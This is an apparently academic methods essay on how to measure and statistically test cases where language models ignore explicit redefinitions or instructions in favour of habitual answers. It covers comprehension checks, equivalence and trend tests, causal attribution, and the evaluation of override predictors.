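In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested models on explicit redefinitions in Boolean algebra, where every variable is true or false. Normally, AB means "A and B", and A + B means "A or B". One prompt redefined AB as A + B and asked for the simplest form of AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. Under the usual definition, it simplifies to B.

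ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, as though the redefinition weren't there, but Claude Haiku 4.5 applied it. On another item, the prompt said that a NAND gate, a basic circuit component, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the opposite of what a real one does. Claude openly rejected this definition and used the standard one, while ChatGPT accepted it.

Both failures end in the habitual answer, but they give different evidence about comprehension. Claude rejected the NAND definition, so it must have read the definition, but it may have taken it for a false statement about real gates instead of a rule for the problem. The answer B doesn't show whether the model missed the redefinition or understood it and then reverted to ordinary algebra.

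Thota and colleagues call such failures "semantic override". They ran no separate comprehension check. Their percentages imply that they used only seven redefinition items, on which the three models made one, one and two errors. These cases can help define what should count as an override, but there are too few to show how common overrides are.

### Is a distorted reading an override?

There is a good argument for saying yes. The prior caused the failure, and the same model might apply the same words correctly to an unfamiliar puzzle. If weakening the prior would restore the correct reading, the user has lost control of the answer because of the prior. Excluding the case just because the prior acted at an earlier step may seem arbitrary. In the rabbit puzzle, the model even considered the correct reading before discarding it.

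However, an override by definition requires understanding, and a model that settles on "temporarily infertile" is answering a different question from the one the user asked. The remedy may also differ, since clearer wording could fix a misreading but might not help a model that already understands. Assuming a typing error can be reasonable, because users do leave out words.

The disagreement is about whether understanding an instruction means being able to read it correctly in general or reading it correctly on this occasion. A neutral control measures the general ability. For override labels, the reading on this occasion matters more, because a predictor has to detect what is happening in one response. A researcher could therefore label distorted readings "misreading caused by the prior" and reserve "override" for cases with evidence that the model retained the correct reading. The study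 can report both rates so that readers who prefer a broader definition of override can add them.

Telling the model that the prompt contains no typos helps with some borderline cases. Jang and colleagues tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem was written correctly and had to be followed. On altered competition problems, accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint. This suggests that distrust of the prompt caused some of the errors, although each figure has an uncertainty of about 7 points. The remaining errors are harder to explain as attempts to correct a supposed typo.

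The model's written reasoning can be evidence of a distorted reading, but missing reasoning proves little. In the table above, o4-mini appears to have understood only 40% of the puzzles. OpenAI doesn't show users the full reasoning of its o-series models, so the judge may have missed understanding that wasn't in the visible text.

### How discarding failed items can mislead

One option is to discard every item on which the model fails the comprehension check, but this can leave models being compared on different sets of puzzles. When all responses count, o4-mini trails ChatGPT-4o by 29 points. The gap falls to 7 points when only responses that passed the judge's check count, but that comparison includes most of ChatGPT-4o's responses and only a minority of o4-mini's, which may have involved easier puzzles.

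The same problem arises between levels of prior strength if a stronger prior makes instructions harder to understand. Suppose a researcher tests the same 100 items, 50 worded plainly and 50 awkwardly, before and after training that strengthens the habitual answers. The stronger prior doesn't affect comprehension of the plain items, but the model now understands only 10 of the awkward ones. Whenever it misreads an item, it gives the habitual answer.

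| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides on plain items | 5 of 50 understood (10%) | 10 of 50 understood (20%) |
| Overrides on awkward items | 20 of 50 understood (40%) | 5 of 10 understood (50%) |
| Overrides after discarding misread items | 25 of 100 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Habitual answers on all items | 25 of 100 (25%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

The override rate rises by 10 points for both kinds of item. It appears unchanged when the researcher discards the misread items, because most of the remaining items at the strong level are plain ones, which rarely produce overrides. Keeping every item overstates the rise, because the 30-point increase includes 40 misreadings. Researchers should report both results. If both rise, the conclusion doesn't depend on how they treated the failures. If the results differ as much as they do here, the prior has affected comprehension and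 neither figure is sufficient by itself.

When the same items appear at every level, the researcher can make a better comparison by keeping only the items that the model understood at all levels. Here, those are the 50 plain items and the same 10 awkward ones. If those 10 are typical of the awkward items, the model overrides 5 + 4 = 9 of the 60 with a weak prior and 10 + 5 = 15 with a strong one. The rate rises from 15% to 25%, which matches the true 10-point increase. The result applies only to the items kept, so the study should still report how many were dropped.

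Discarding items is also unreliable when the check is noisy, because a model that understands an item only half the time may pass by luck and then fail the real test. Kawada and Kellis dealt with a similar problem in their arithmetic study by drawing 48 answers to each question. They used half of the answers to choose questions of suitable difficulty and the other half to measure how well the model did on them. A comprehension study can likewise use one set of responses to select items and a fresh set to estimate comprehension on them.

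### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a model understands 96 of 100 instructions with a weak prior and 94 of 100 with a strong one. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.5, but this doesn't show that comprehension stayed constant. With only 100 instructions per condition, the same test would miss a real fall from 96% to 89% about half the time. Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence that an effect is absent.

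An equivalence test starts from the assumption that comprehension changed by a meaningful amount, and checks whether the data rule this out. The researcher chooses the smallest change that would matter, such as 5 percentage points. One test checks whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more, and another checks whether they rule out a rise of that size. If both succeed at the 5% significance level, the researcher can conclude that any change is smaller than 5 points. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains that this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between -5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end.

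For two separate groups of items with scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ and *n* items in each, the interval is approximately:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.645 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

| Items at each level | Understood, weak prior | Understood, strong prior | 90% interval for the fall (points) | Ordinary test | Equivalence within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 94 | −3.1 to 7.1 | p ≈ 0.52 | Not shown |
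| 1,000 | 960 | 940 | 0.4 to 3.6 | p ≈ 0.04 | Shown |

With 1,000 items, the ordinary test finds a significant difference, but the equivalence test shows that it is smaller than 5 points. Comprehension has probably fallen slightly, but not by enough to matter under the chosen limit. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models similarly had detectable differences between the languages, but all were under 5 points and within the study's limit of 10. With 100 items, failing the equivalence test doesn't mean that comprehension changed, because there are too few items to tell.

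### Choosing a limit and the number of items

Anyone can pass the test by setting a wide enough limit after seeing the results. Singh (2026, *Certifying Compressed Language Models*) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found that none came with a numerical limit stated in advance.

A sensible limit depends on the size of the effect the study is trying to explain. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a limit of 5 points because the main differences between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for limits of 3 and 7. If override labels rise by 24 points and comprehension falls by less than 5, new misreadings can account for fewer than 5 of the 24 points.

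Items the model misreads at every level could account for more, as in the third version of the invented example, so the researcher also needs to set a minimum for comprehension. A score of 94 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest limit its data would pass instead of using a single cutoff, so readers can apply their own standard. In the example above, that limit is 7.1 points with 100 items at each level and 3.6 points with 1,000.

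The number of items also needs planning. If true comprehension is 95% at both levels, a study with separate items needs about 330 at each to have an 80% chance of passing a 5-point limit. If it really falls from 96% to 94%, the study needs about 650, because the true difference is already 2 points toward the limit. (The planning formula that Singh gives would produce a smaller number in the first case, about 235, but the chance of passing would then be nearer 60%, since both tests have to succeed.)

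Using the same items at every level can reduce these numbers considerably. The experiment with invented sayings would test all 200 sayings at each dose. Suppose that between the lowest and highest doses the model stops understanding the instruction for 6 sayings and starts understanding it for 2, so its score falls from 96% to 94%. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives an interval for the drop of −1.6 to 5.6 points, which fails. Comparing each saying with itself gives about −0.3 to 4.3, which passes. The second interval is rough because only 8 sayings changed, but comparing each saying with itself does improve precision.

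Paired results also show changes that don't appear in the totals. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.6 percentage points in accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems. But only the first version was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second was right on another 8.5%. Comprehension could likewise stay at 95% while the model stops understanding some instructions and starts understanding others. Researchers should report both the losses and the gains, especially if the losses are concentrated among the items labeled as overrides.

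Five doses make ten pairs, and comprehension counts as constant only if every pair stays within the limit. The researcher doesn't need the usual correction for multiple tests, because each extra pair makes the conclusion harder to reach.

Equal scores don't show that comprehension stayed constant if the check is too easy to reveal a change. In Kruthof's study, restatement would have passed any equivalence test, because every complete final restatement met his standard. Researchers can test for this problem by adding instructions that models are known to misread, such as ones with an easily missed "not". If scores on those are just as high, the check probably can't detect a loss of comprehension on the conflict items either.

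## How much evidence does it take to show a rising trend?

Suppose a researcher tests 100 conflict items at each of three levels of prior strength, from weakest to strongest, and labels 6, 30 and 20 of the outputs as overrides. The rate rises on average, since the strongest priors produce more overrides than the weakest, but it falls from the second level to the third. Showing that a rate rises at every step usually takes far more data than showing that it rises on average.

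### A positive slope can hide a fall

The standard trend test for rates in ordered groups is the Cochran-Armitage test. The researcher gives each level a score, such as 0, 1 and 2, and the test checks whether the override rate tends to rise with the score. With three equal groups, the result depends mainly on the gap between the lowest and highest levels, here 14 percentage points. If the prior had no effect, every level would share the overall rate of 56 in 300, or 18.7%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap produced by chance, would then be:

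√[0.187 × 0.813 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 0.055

Dividing 0.14 by 0.055 gives a z of about 2.5, which is significant at the usual 5% level because it is above 1.96.

The middle level has little effect on the test result. If 90 of its 100 outputs were overrides, z would still be about 2.0, which would count as a rising trend even though the rate went from 6% to 90% and back down to 20%. *Tests of trend between disease outcomes and ordinal covariates* warns that popular trend tests may not test for monotonicity, which means that a curve never reverses direction.

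Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, discuss the same mistake in finance, where researchers long compared only the highest and lowest groups of assets. To show a rise at every step, they test each pair of neighboring groups and require even the smallest z to exceed the one-sided cutoff of about 1.645. In the example, the first step has a z of 4.7 and the second has −1.6, so the test doesn't show a rise at every step. It doesn't establish a fall at the second step either, because the 95% confidence interval there runs from a drop of 22 points to a rise of 2.

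For override labels, a positive average slope is usually enough to show a rising trend. If the argument is right, labels should become more common as the prior gets stronger, but a real effect can level off near a floor or ceiling. A clear fall at the highest dose would need an explanation, such as training that damaged the model. A researcher can predict a positive slope, set a limit on how far the rate may fall at any step, and check that limit with one half of an equivalence test.

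### Which test should a researcher use?

| Method | What it does | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran-Armitage test | Checks whether the override rate rises with the dose scores | A few doses, different items at each, one answer per item |
| Logistic regression that accounts for repeated items | Estimates how much each step in dose multiplies the odds of an override | Several answers per item, the same items at several doses, or a continuous dose |
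| Kendall's tau | Compares pairs of measurements and subtracts the share that fall with dose from the share that rise | Margins and other graded results, when only the order of the doses is known |
| Isotonic regression | Finds the closest-fitting curve that never falls | Describing an uneven rise |

For rates of 6, 30 and 20, two of the three pairs rise and one falls, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Three rates are too few for a significance test, since even a perfect rising order would occur by chance one time in six. Tau is more useful on the individual margins.

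Isotonic regression would replace the last two rates with their average, giving 6, 25 and 25. Because the method can't produce a falling curve, a rising fit isn't evidence of a rising trend. The researcher has to test whether the fitted curve fits much better than a flat line.

No trend test is best for every dose-response shape (Hothorn, Vaeth and Hothorn, 2009, *Trend tests for the evaluation of exposure-response relationships in epidemiological exposure studies*). For 100 items at each of four doses, the table compares the Cochran-Armitage test with a test of the top dose against the average of the other three.

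| Override rates | z, Cochran-Armitage | z, top dose against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5%, 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 5%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The second test is better at finding a late jump but misses an early one. A researcher who expects a strong instruction to hold until the prior passes some threshold could choose it in advance. If the researcher has no such expectation, Hothorn and colleagues suggest running several such comparisons and taking the largest result, with a cutoff adjusted for the number of comparisons. *A Survival-Adjusted Quantal-Response Test for Analysis of Tumor Incidence Rates* offers another compromise by combining the Cochran-Armitage test with methods that assume only that the curve never falls.

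### Do the override-gap tiers show a trend?

Cheng and colleagues tested adapters made from false documents with no instruction to obey them. They write that the decline in Gemma's accuracy across their three judgment-based tiers "is not noise", but they don't report a trend test on it.

The published accuracies correspond to 91 failures on 194 questions, or 46.9%. If the tiers made no difference, we would expect that failure rate in each one.

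| Tier | Questions | Failures | Expected failures | Difference | Score | Score × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 64 | 27 | 30.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 61 | 27 | 28.6 | −1.6 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Deep | 69 | 37 | 32.4 | +4.6 | 2 | +9.3 |

The last column adds up to 7.65 before rounding. To find its standard error, multiply the variance of a single answer by the spread of the scores:

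- Variance of one answer: 0.469 × 0.531 = 0.249
- Spread of the scores: (61 × 1² + 69 × 2²) − (61 × 1 + 69 × 2)²/194 = 132.9
- Standard error: √(0.249 × 132.9) = 5.75

So z is 7.65/5.75, or about 1.33, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.18. The tiers alone don't establish a trend. Giving the light and medium tiers the same score raises z only to 1.39.

The evidence is weaker than this because the 194 questions cover only 72 facts, each with two or three wordings. If the answers to different wordings were independent, about 48 facts would have a mix of right and wrong answers, but only 14 did. Gemma got every wording right for 32 facts and every wording wrong for 26, so a second or third wording added little information.

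A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per fact and ρ measures how similar their answers are. The 14 mixed facts imply a ρ of about 0.7, which makes the standard error about 1.5 times as large. That reduces z to about 0.9 and raises the p-value to nearly 0.4.

Results from the other two models don't help show a rising trend. Accuracy on deep facts was only about 2 points below the overall average for both Mistral (53.6% against 55.8%) and Qwen (33.3% against 35.6%).

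A separate analysis that groups the questions by Gemma's own log-probabilities gives a much stronger result. The fall from 68% to 16% between the outer quarters is about five standard errors, and more than three after the same correction. The judgment tiers were probably a poor measure of prior strength.

### When the average rises but individual items don't

In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) set a threshold for monotonicity before training 45 small language models on speech to young children. The models covered three sizes and three lengths of training. Each prompt introduced two objects, such as a ball and a cup, and repeated the name of one of them zero to three times. The model then had to name an object. The dose was repetition in the prompt, with no instruction or false document, so the study is useful here only for its statistics.

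The outcome was the margin of the repeated noun over the other one. For each of the nine combinations of size and training length, Cacioli tested five noun pairs in five models trained from different random seeds. The prediction was that in every combination, more than half of these 25 cases would rise at every step. Here are five of the nine results:

| Model size | Passes through the training text | Cases that rose at every step | Average rise per repetition (nats) |
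|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 25 of 25 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 5 | 25 of 25 | 1.08 |
| Large | 5 | 20 of 25 | 1.16 |
| Large | 10 | 15 of 25 | 0.98 |
| Large | 20 | 12 of 25 | 1.07 |

All nine average slopes and all nine values of Kendall's tau were positive. But the large models with the most training, which were the best at predicting text, missed the threshold by one case. Their average slope was almost the same as that of the medium models after 5 passes, for which every case rose at every step.

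Missing the threshold by one case means little by itself. Even if the 25 cases were independent, 12 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 67%. Four doses would come out in perfect rising order by chance only one time in 24, so 12 of 25 is still strong evidence of a tendency to rise. The decline across the table is more informative than whether the result passed the threshold.

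Cacioli argues that the best models had learned that speakers eventually change the subject, so a third mention makes a fourth less likely. This explanation fits the reversals at later repetitions. It less easily explains why, in the large models with the most training, even the first repetition raised the margin in only 60% of cases.

The p-values for tau also look too small. They match a calculation that treats all 100 measurements in each combination as independent, but those measurements came from only five noun pairs.

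For yes-or-no labels, the equivalent measure would be the share of items that switch from the instructed answer to the habitual one and never switch back. The same threshold can't apply, because a single answer can't rise more than once.

### How many doses, and how many items at each?

The next table gives the approximate number of items needed per dose for an 80% chance of success. It assumes different items at each dose, one answer per item, a two-sided trend test, and Romano and Wolf's standard for a rise at every step.

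| True override rates | To show a positive trend | To show a rise at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 27%, 73%, 95% | Under 10 | 45 |
| 6%, 14%, 30% | 40 | 180 |
| 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 12.5%, 15% | 110 | 3,200 |

The last row shows a modest rise divided into many small steps. Extra doses reveal more of the curve's shape but make each step harder to distinguish from chance. Three doses are the minimum for seeing any bend, and four or five are reasonable if the main claim is a positive trend. Testing the same items at every dose usually reduces the sample size needed.

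The result also depends on how the doses are scored. Suppose sayings with 1, 4, 16 and 64 exposures produce 2, 4, 6 and 8 overrides out of 40 each. With scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which treat each fourfold increase as an equal step, z is 2.14 and p is 0.03. With the raw exposures as scores, z is 1.90 and p is 0.06. The scores, including the one for zero exposures, need to be chosen in advance, because a researcher who chose them after seeing the results could choose whether the trend was significant.

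When prior strength is a continuous measure, such as a margin, cutting it into tiers throws away information and lets the researcher choose the boundaries. Mabikwa, Greenwood and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the reporting of categorised quantitative variables in observational epidemiological studies*, found that 14 of 23 medical studies had cut their main continuous measure into groups, and only one explained its choice. It is better to use the continuous measure in the regression and keep tiers for displaying the results.

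Some doses may produce no overrides. A logistic regression that treats each dose as a separate category has no finite estimate for such a dose. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, had this problem with a group that had no events in 600 responses, and reported an upper bound instead. For independent items, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so zero overrides in 40 items is compatible with a rate of about 7%.

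### Repeated answers, wordings and training runs

Asking a model the same question 20 times doesn't produce 20 independent items. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that ignoring how answers are grouped by question can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more. It recommends reporting the number of groups and how similar the results are within each group.

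Logistic regression can account for repeated answers to the same item in two main ways. Generalized estimating equations fit an average slope and base its standard error on how results vary between items. A mixed model gives each item its own baseline and can let the slope vary between items. A cluster bootstrap is a useful check on either method. It repeatedly draws whole items at random, with all their answers, and recalculates the trend each time.

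These methods need many items. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats 20 items as barely enough for the first kind of standard error, even with 840 trials, and plans 480 for its full study.

Testing the same item repeatedly doesn't always weaken the evidence. In the override-gap study, each fact belonged to one tier, so a fact that was unusually hard to override could raise the failure rate of that tier alone. In the proposed experiment, each invented saying receives every dose, so a correction designed for separate groups would make the result look less certain than it is.

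Testing several wordings shows whether a trend depends on one phrasing. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the deep questions in five styles, accuracy with a boosted adapter ranged from 59% to 71%. That 12-point range is about as large as the difference between Gemma's light and deep tiers with the ordinary adapter. If a researcher used plain wording for weak priors and elaborate wording for strong ones, the wording alone could create a trend of that size, so every wording should appear at every dose.

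Testing a thousand sayings in one fine-tuned model can give a precise slope for that model, but it can't show how much the slope would change if the model were trained with another random seed. The study should therefore report the slope for each seed.

### What about outputs that match neither answer?

Leaving out outputs that match neither answer can hide a rising trend. Suppose 100 weak-prior items produce 10 overrides, 50 instructed answers and 40 outputs that match neither, while 100 strong-prior items produce 15, 75 and 10. Overrides rise from 10% to 15% of all items, but stay at 16.7% of the outputs that match one of the two answers (10 of 60, then 15 of 90).

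The main analysis should keep every conflict item in the denominator, because the override rate is a share of conflict items. The study should also report how many outputs matched neither answer at each dose, and repeat the analysis without them.

Jeripity Venkata handled such replies in four ways in the document-conflict study. Counting them as resistance to the document roughly halved the association between popularity and DeepSeek's answers, from 0.32 to 0.17, but the association remained significant. Gemini's trend disappeared when they were counted this way. It was also not significant in a comparison of popularity groups that treated "neither" as a third outcome (p = 0.094).

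### Testing several models

Testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will show a trend by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. With no correction, at least one of the six comparisons was significant 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% cutoff by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. In a comparison of six real models, 5 of 15 differences were significant before correction and 3 afterward.

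The choice of correction can change whether a result counts as significant. With five models, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.01, so Gemini's p-value of 0.013 in the regression on page views would fail. It passes under the Holm method, which controls the same risk but relaxes the cutoff after each significant result. The other four models had p-values below 0.001, so Gemini is tested last, against a cutoff of 0.05. Gemini's result also passes under the method Jeripity Venkata used, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

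A single test of the average slope across models avoids some of this, but one model with a steep curve could produce the whole result, so the study should also report each model's slope and confidence interval. *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* similarly argues for reporting the size and shape of a trend, not just whether it is significant.

### What to fix before running the study

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how context and wording affect factual recall, froze its final sets of questions before running models on them. A study of override labels should fix the following before collecting its main results:

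- whether the claim is a positive average trend or a rise at every step, and which test will decide it
- the doses, their scores and any boundaries between tiers
- the smallest rise worth detecting, and the number of items needed to detect it
- the wordings and training seeds, and how the analysis will handle repeated items
- how to count outputs that match neither answer
- which models to test, and how to correct for testing several

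## Can the result label single outputs and test a predictor?

A predictor has to learn from labels on individual outputs, and a rising trend can't confirm that any particular label is correct. If certain assumptions hold, though, the trend can show what share of the failures the prior probably caused.

### What share of the failures does the stronger prior explain?

In the example with 6, 14 and 30 override labels per 100 items, the strongest priors produced 24 more labels than the weakest. Epidemiologists call the surplus, as a share of all cases in the exposed group, the excess fraction:

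excess fraction = (30 − 6) / 30 = 80%

With only 100 items at each level, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 91%.

The result alone does not show that a given failure at the highest level has an 80% chance of being due to the stronger prior. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls this inference a common fallacy. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out when it is justified. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur. Here, it is the chance that an item labeled at the highest level would not have been labeled if its prior had been weak.

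This probability equals the excess fraction if two conditions hold. The groups must not differ in anything else that affects the labels, and a stronger prior must never prevent an override that a weaker one would have produced. The table shows what can still be concluded when a condition fails.

| Does anything else differ? | Can a stronger prior prevent an override? | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
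| No | No | 80% |
| No | Yes | 80% to 100% |
| Yes, and 15 of the strong-prior items would have failed even with weak priors | No | (30 − 15) / 30 = 50% |
| Yes, by an unknown amount | Yes or no | Anything from 0% to 100% |

The third row requires knowing how the strong-prior items would behave with weak priors, which usually takes an experiment. Most studies of already trained models belong in the last row, because famous and obscure items differ in many ways besides prior strength.

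The second condition is doubtful too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists in which a constraint ruled out the wrong candidate. The constraint was part of the question's content, not an instruction to set a habit aside. In every model setting, errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one (17% instead of 34% in one Claude setting). The questions differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that fame prevented errors. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as the one between a person and an award, rather than to fame itself.

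The excess fraction can also miss overrides. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes cases that would not have happened without an exposure from cases that the exposure caused but something else would have caused later. *Causal models in epidemiology* reports that, because of this second kind of case, the usual formulas generally underestimate the share of cases an exposure causes. A model's answer has no date of onset, but it can have two sufficient causes. If a prompt is ambiguous enough to cause a failure by itself, the answer may still come from a strong habit. Some of the six failures at the weakest level may also be overrides, since a weak prior could still override the instruction.

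### Following the same item

Testing the same item with a weak and a strong prior narrows the range. Suppose a researcher runs the exposure experiment on 100 invented sayings and compares the copy of the model that saw each saying once with the copy that saw it 64 times.

| | Instructed answer after 64 exposures | Override after 64 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer after 1 exposure | 68 | 26 |
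| Override after 1 exposure | 2 | 4 |

The totals are still 6 and 30, but the researcher now knows which 26 of the 30 overrides (87%) were absent with the weaker prior. Two sayings produced an override only with the weaker prior. Either the stronger prior prevented those overrides, or the two copies differ by chance.

Repeating the training with other random seeds helps tell these apart. A saying that produces an override in all three copies with 64 exposures, and in none of the three with one exposure, is a good but uncertain candidate for an individual label. If all 200 sayings in the full experiment had a 50% chance of an override at both doses, about three would show this pattern by chance.

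Zhang and Emami's adjustable memorization offers another way to make matched copies. It affected even text that appeared only once in training. When they raised the memorization setting from 0 to 0.6, the average negative log-likelihood of the endings of these passages fell from 3.42 to 2.94. But the setting changes the whole model, so each copy would need its own neutral controls and comprehension checks.

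When retraining is impractical, a neutral control word allows a comparison within one model. If the model follows a redefinition of "class" but not the same redefinition of "doctor", the learned associations of "doctor" probably caused the failure. This evidence is weaker than retraining, because the two words may differ in other ways. Averaging over several neutral words, as Wang did, reduces the risk that the label depends on one unusual word.

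### Grades instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no label is the same whether the model barely complied or complied easily. The researcher can keep more information by recording the margins for the neutral control and the conflict item. In the table below, positive margins favor the instructed answer. The first row is Wang's "doctor" item and the others are invented. The percentages assume the software samples between the two answers.

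| Neutral margin (nats) | Conflict margin (nats) | Chance of habitual answer, neutral | Chance of habitual answer, conflict | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +16.6 | +8.0 | Almost 0% | 0.03% | Interference without an override |
| +4 | −2 | 2% | 88% | Strong evidence of an override |
| +0.3 | −0.2 | 43% | 55% | Too close to call |
| −1 | −5 | 73% | 99% | Likely to fail anyway |

The earlier formula gives an excess fraction for each item. In the second row, the fraction is (88 − 2) / 88, or about 98%, so a habitual answer there almost certainly depends on the familiar word. In the last row, it is about 26%. A yes-or-no label would mark both outputs as overrides, and a predictor would learn from both equally.

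These grades count as evidence of an override only if the model passes a comprehension check on that item, so the record should include the result of the check. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the probability of necessity to outcomes with several ordered levels. A researcher could use it to ask how likely it is that an output graded as an override would have shown only interference if the prior had been weaker. The paper also gives bounds for when the assumptions fail.

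### A predictor that recognizes only fame

Suppose a predictor detects whether a quote is famous and nothing else. Researchers often score predictors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen override gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-override, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. With 100 weak-prior items and 6 overrides, and 100 strong-prior items and 30 overrides, the pairs work out as follows:

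| Override comes from | Non-override comes from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tier | Weak tier | 30 × 94 = 2,820 | 2,820 |
| Either tier | The same tier | 30 × 70 + 6 × 94 = 2,664 | 1,332 |
| Weak tier | Strong tier | 6 × 70 = 420 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **5,904** | **4,152** |

The AUC is 4,152 / 5,904, or about 0.70. Within either tier it is exactly 0.50, because every item gets the same score. The predictor separates famous quotes from less famous ones, but it can't identify which prompts within a tier will produce an override. A successful dose-response test favors this shortcut, since a steeper rise gives a higher AUC.

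Researchers have found the same problem in predictors of other failures. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly attempted the same tasks, mostly in programming. On one large set of runs, a score based only on how often each task failed reached an AUC of 0.945 overall but 0.500 among runs of the same task. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a difficulty score reached 0.92, while predictors that read the agent's run reached only 0.62 to 0.63. Adding these predictors' scores to task difficulty and the model's identity did not improve prediction in any of 18 configurations.

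Reading a model's internal activity doesn't avoid the problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published probe, a simple classifier that predicts from internal activity whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. After four tokens of the model's reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.849 across problems. When Bulut compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, the AUC fell to 0.496, which is about chance.

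Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a small text encoder to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer factual questions correctly. The encoder saw only the questions and had no access to Llama, but its AUC was 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the dataset. On the dataset where the encoder scored 0.83, a probe of Llama's own activity reached 0.89. When the training and test questions covered different subjects, the probe dropped to 0.70 and the encoder to 0.58. The probe therefore seems to detect something beyond the topic of the question, but much less than its original score suggests.

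Familiarity doesn't always predict whether a model will follow an instruction. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that the model's perplexity on a prompt, a measure of how unfamiliar the text is, predicted instruction following at close to chance. A study of overrides should therefore test how well popularity alone predicts them on the study's own items, and report that score beside the predictor's.

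A predictor that uses only fame can still be useful for deciding which prompts to check again. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that allocating a fixed budget by task difficulty solved more tasks than stopping runs that looked unpromising. But the fame-only predictor's score shouldn't be presented as evidence that it detects overrides.

### Scoring within each dose

The remedy is to compare overrides only with non-overrides at the same dose, then combine the results. *ROCnReg* (2020), a guide to software for evaluating medical tests, describes a standard version of this method by Janes and Pepe. It averages the ROC curves (the curves used to calculate the AUC) for each group of patients, weighting each curve by the group's share of all diseased patients. Here, the weight for each dose would be its share of all overrides.

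Pooling can also make a good predictor look bad. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) explains that this can happen when different groups need different thresholds. Suppose a predictor ranks every override above every non-override within each tier, but gives all weak-prior items higher scores than all strong-prior items. Its AUC is 1.00 within each tier but 0.52 overall.

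Scoring a predictor within each prior-strength tier takes more data. With 6 overrides among 100 weak-prior items, a useless predictor could easily score anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74 on that tier. Combining both tiers narrows the range to about 0.39 to 0.61, so a score of 0.58 would be weak evidence that the predictor works.

Researchers should also test the predictor on doses and sayings that were absent from its training. They could train it on sayings with 1 and 16 exposures and test it on different sayings with 4 and 64, still scoring each dose separately. All versions of a saying must stay on the same side of the train-test split. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found that separating paired examples distorted a probe's measured accuracy. At one layer of the model, accuracy was 24% when near-identical examples with opposite labels were split between the training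 and test sets, and 56% when they were kept together.

Predictors should be scored separately on the strong-prior items where the model followed the instruction. The fame detector can catch 30 of the 36 overrides by flagging the whole strong tier, but it then also flags all 70 of these items. A predictor that recognizes overrides should leave most of those 70 unflagged.

Even at the same dose, some sayings may produce more overrides than others, and a predictor may learn to recognize those sayings. Comparing an override with a success on the same item would remove this advantage. But sampling one model repeatedly won't provide a useful comparison if the predictor reads internal activity before the answer begins, because the same model and prompt produce the same activity, apart from rounding. The researcher would have to compare copies trained with different seeds, or let the predictor read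 the model's reasoning as it develops.

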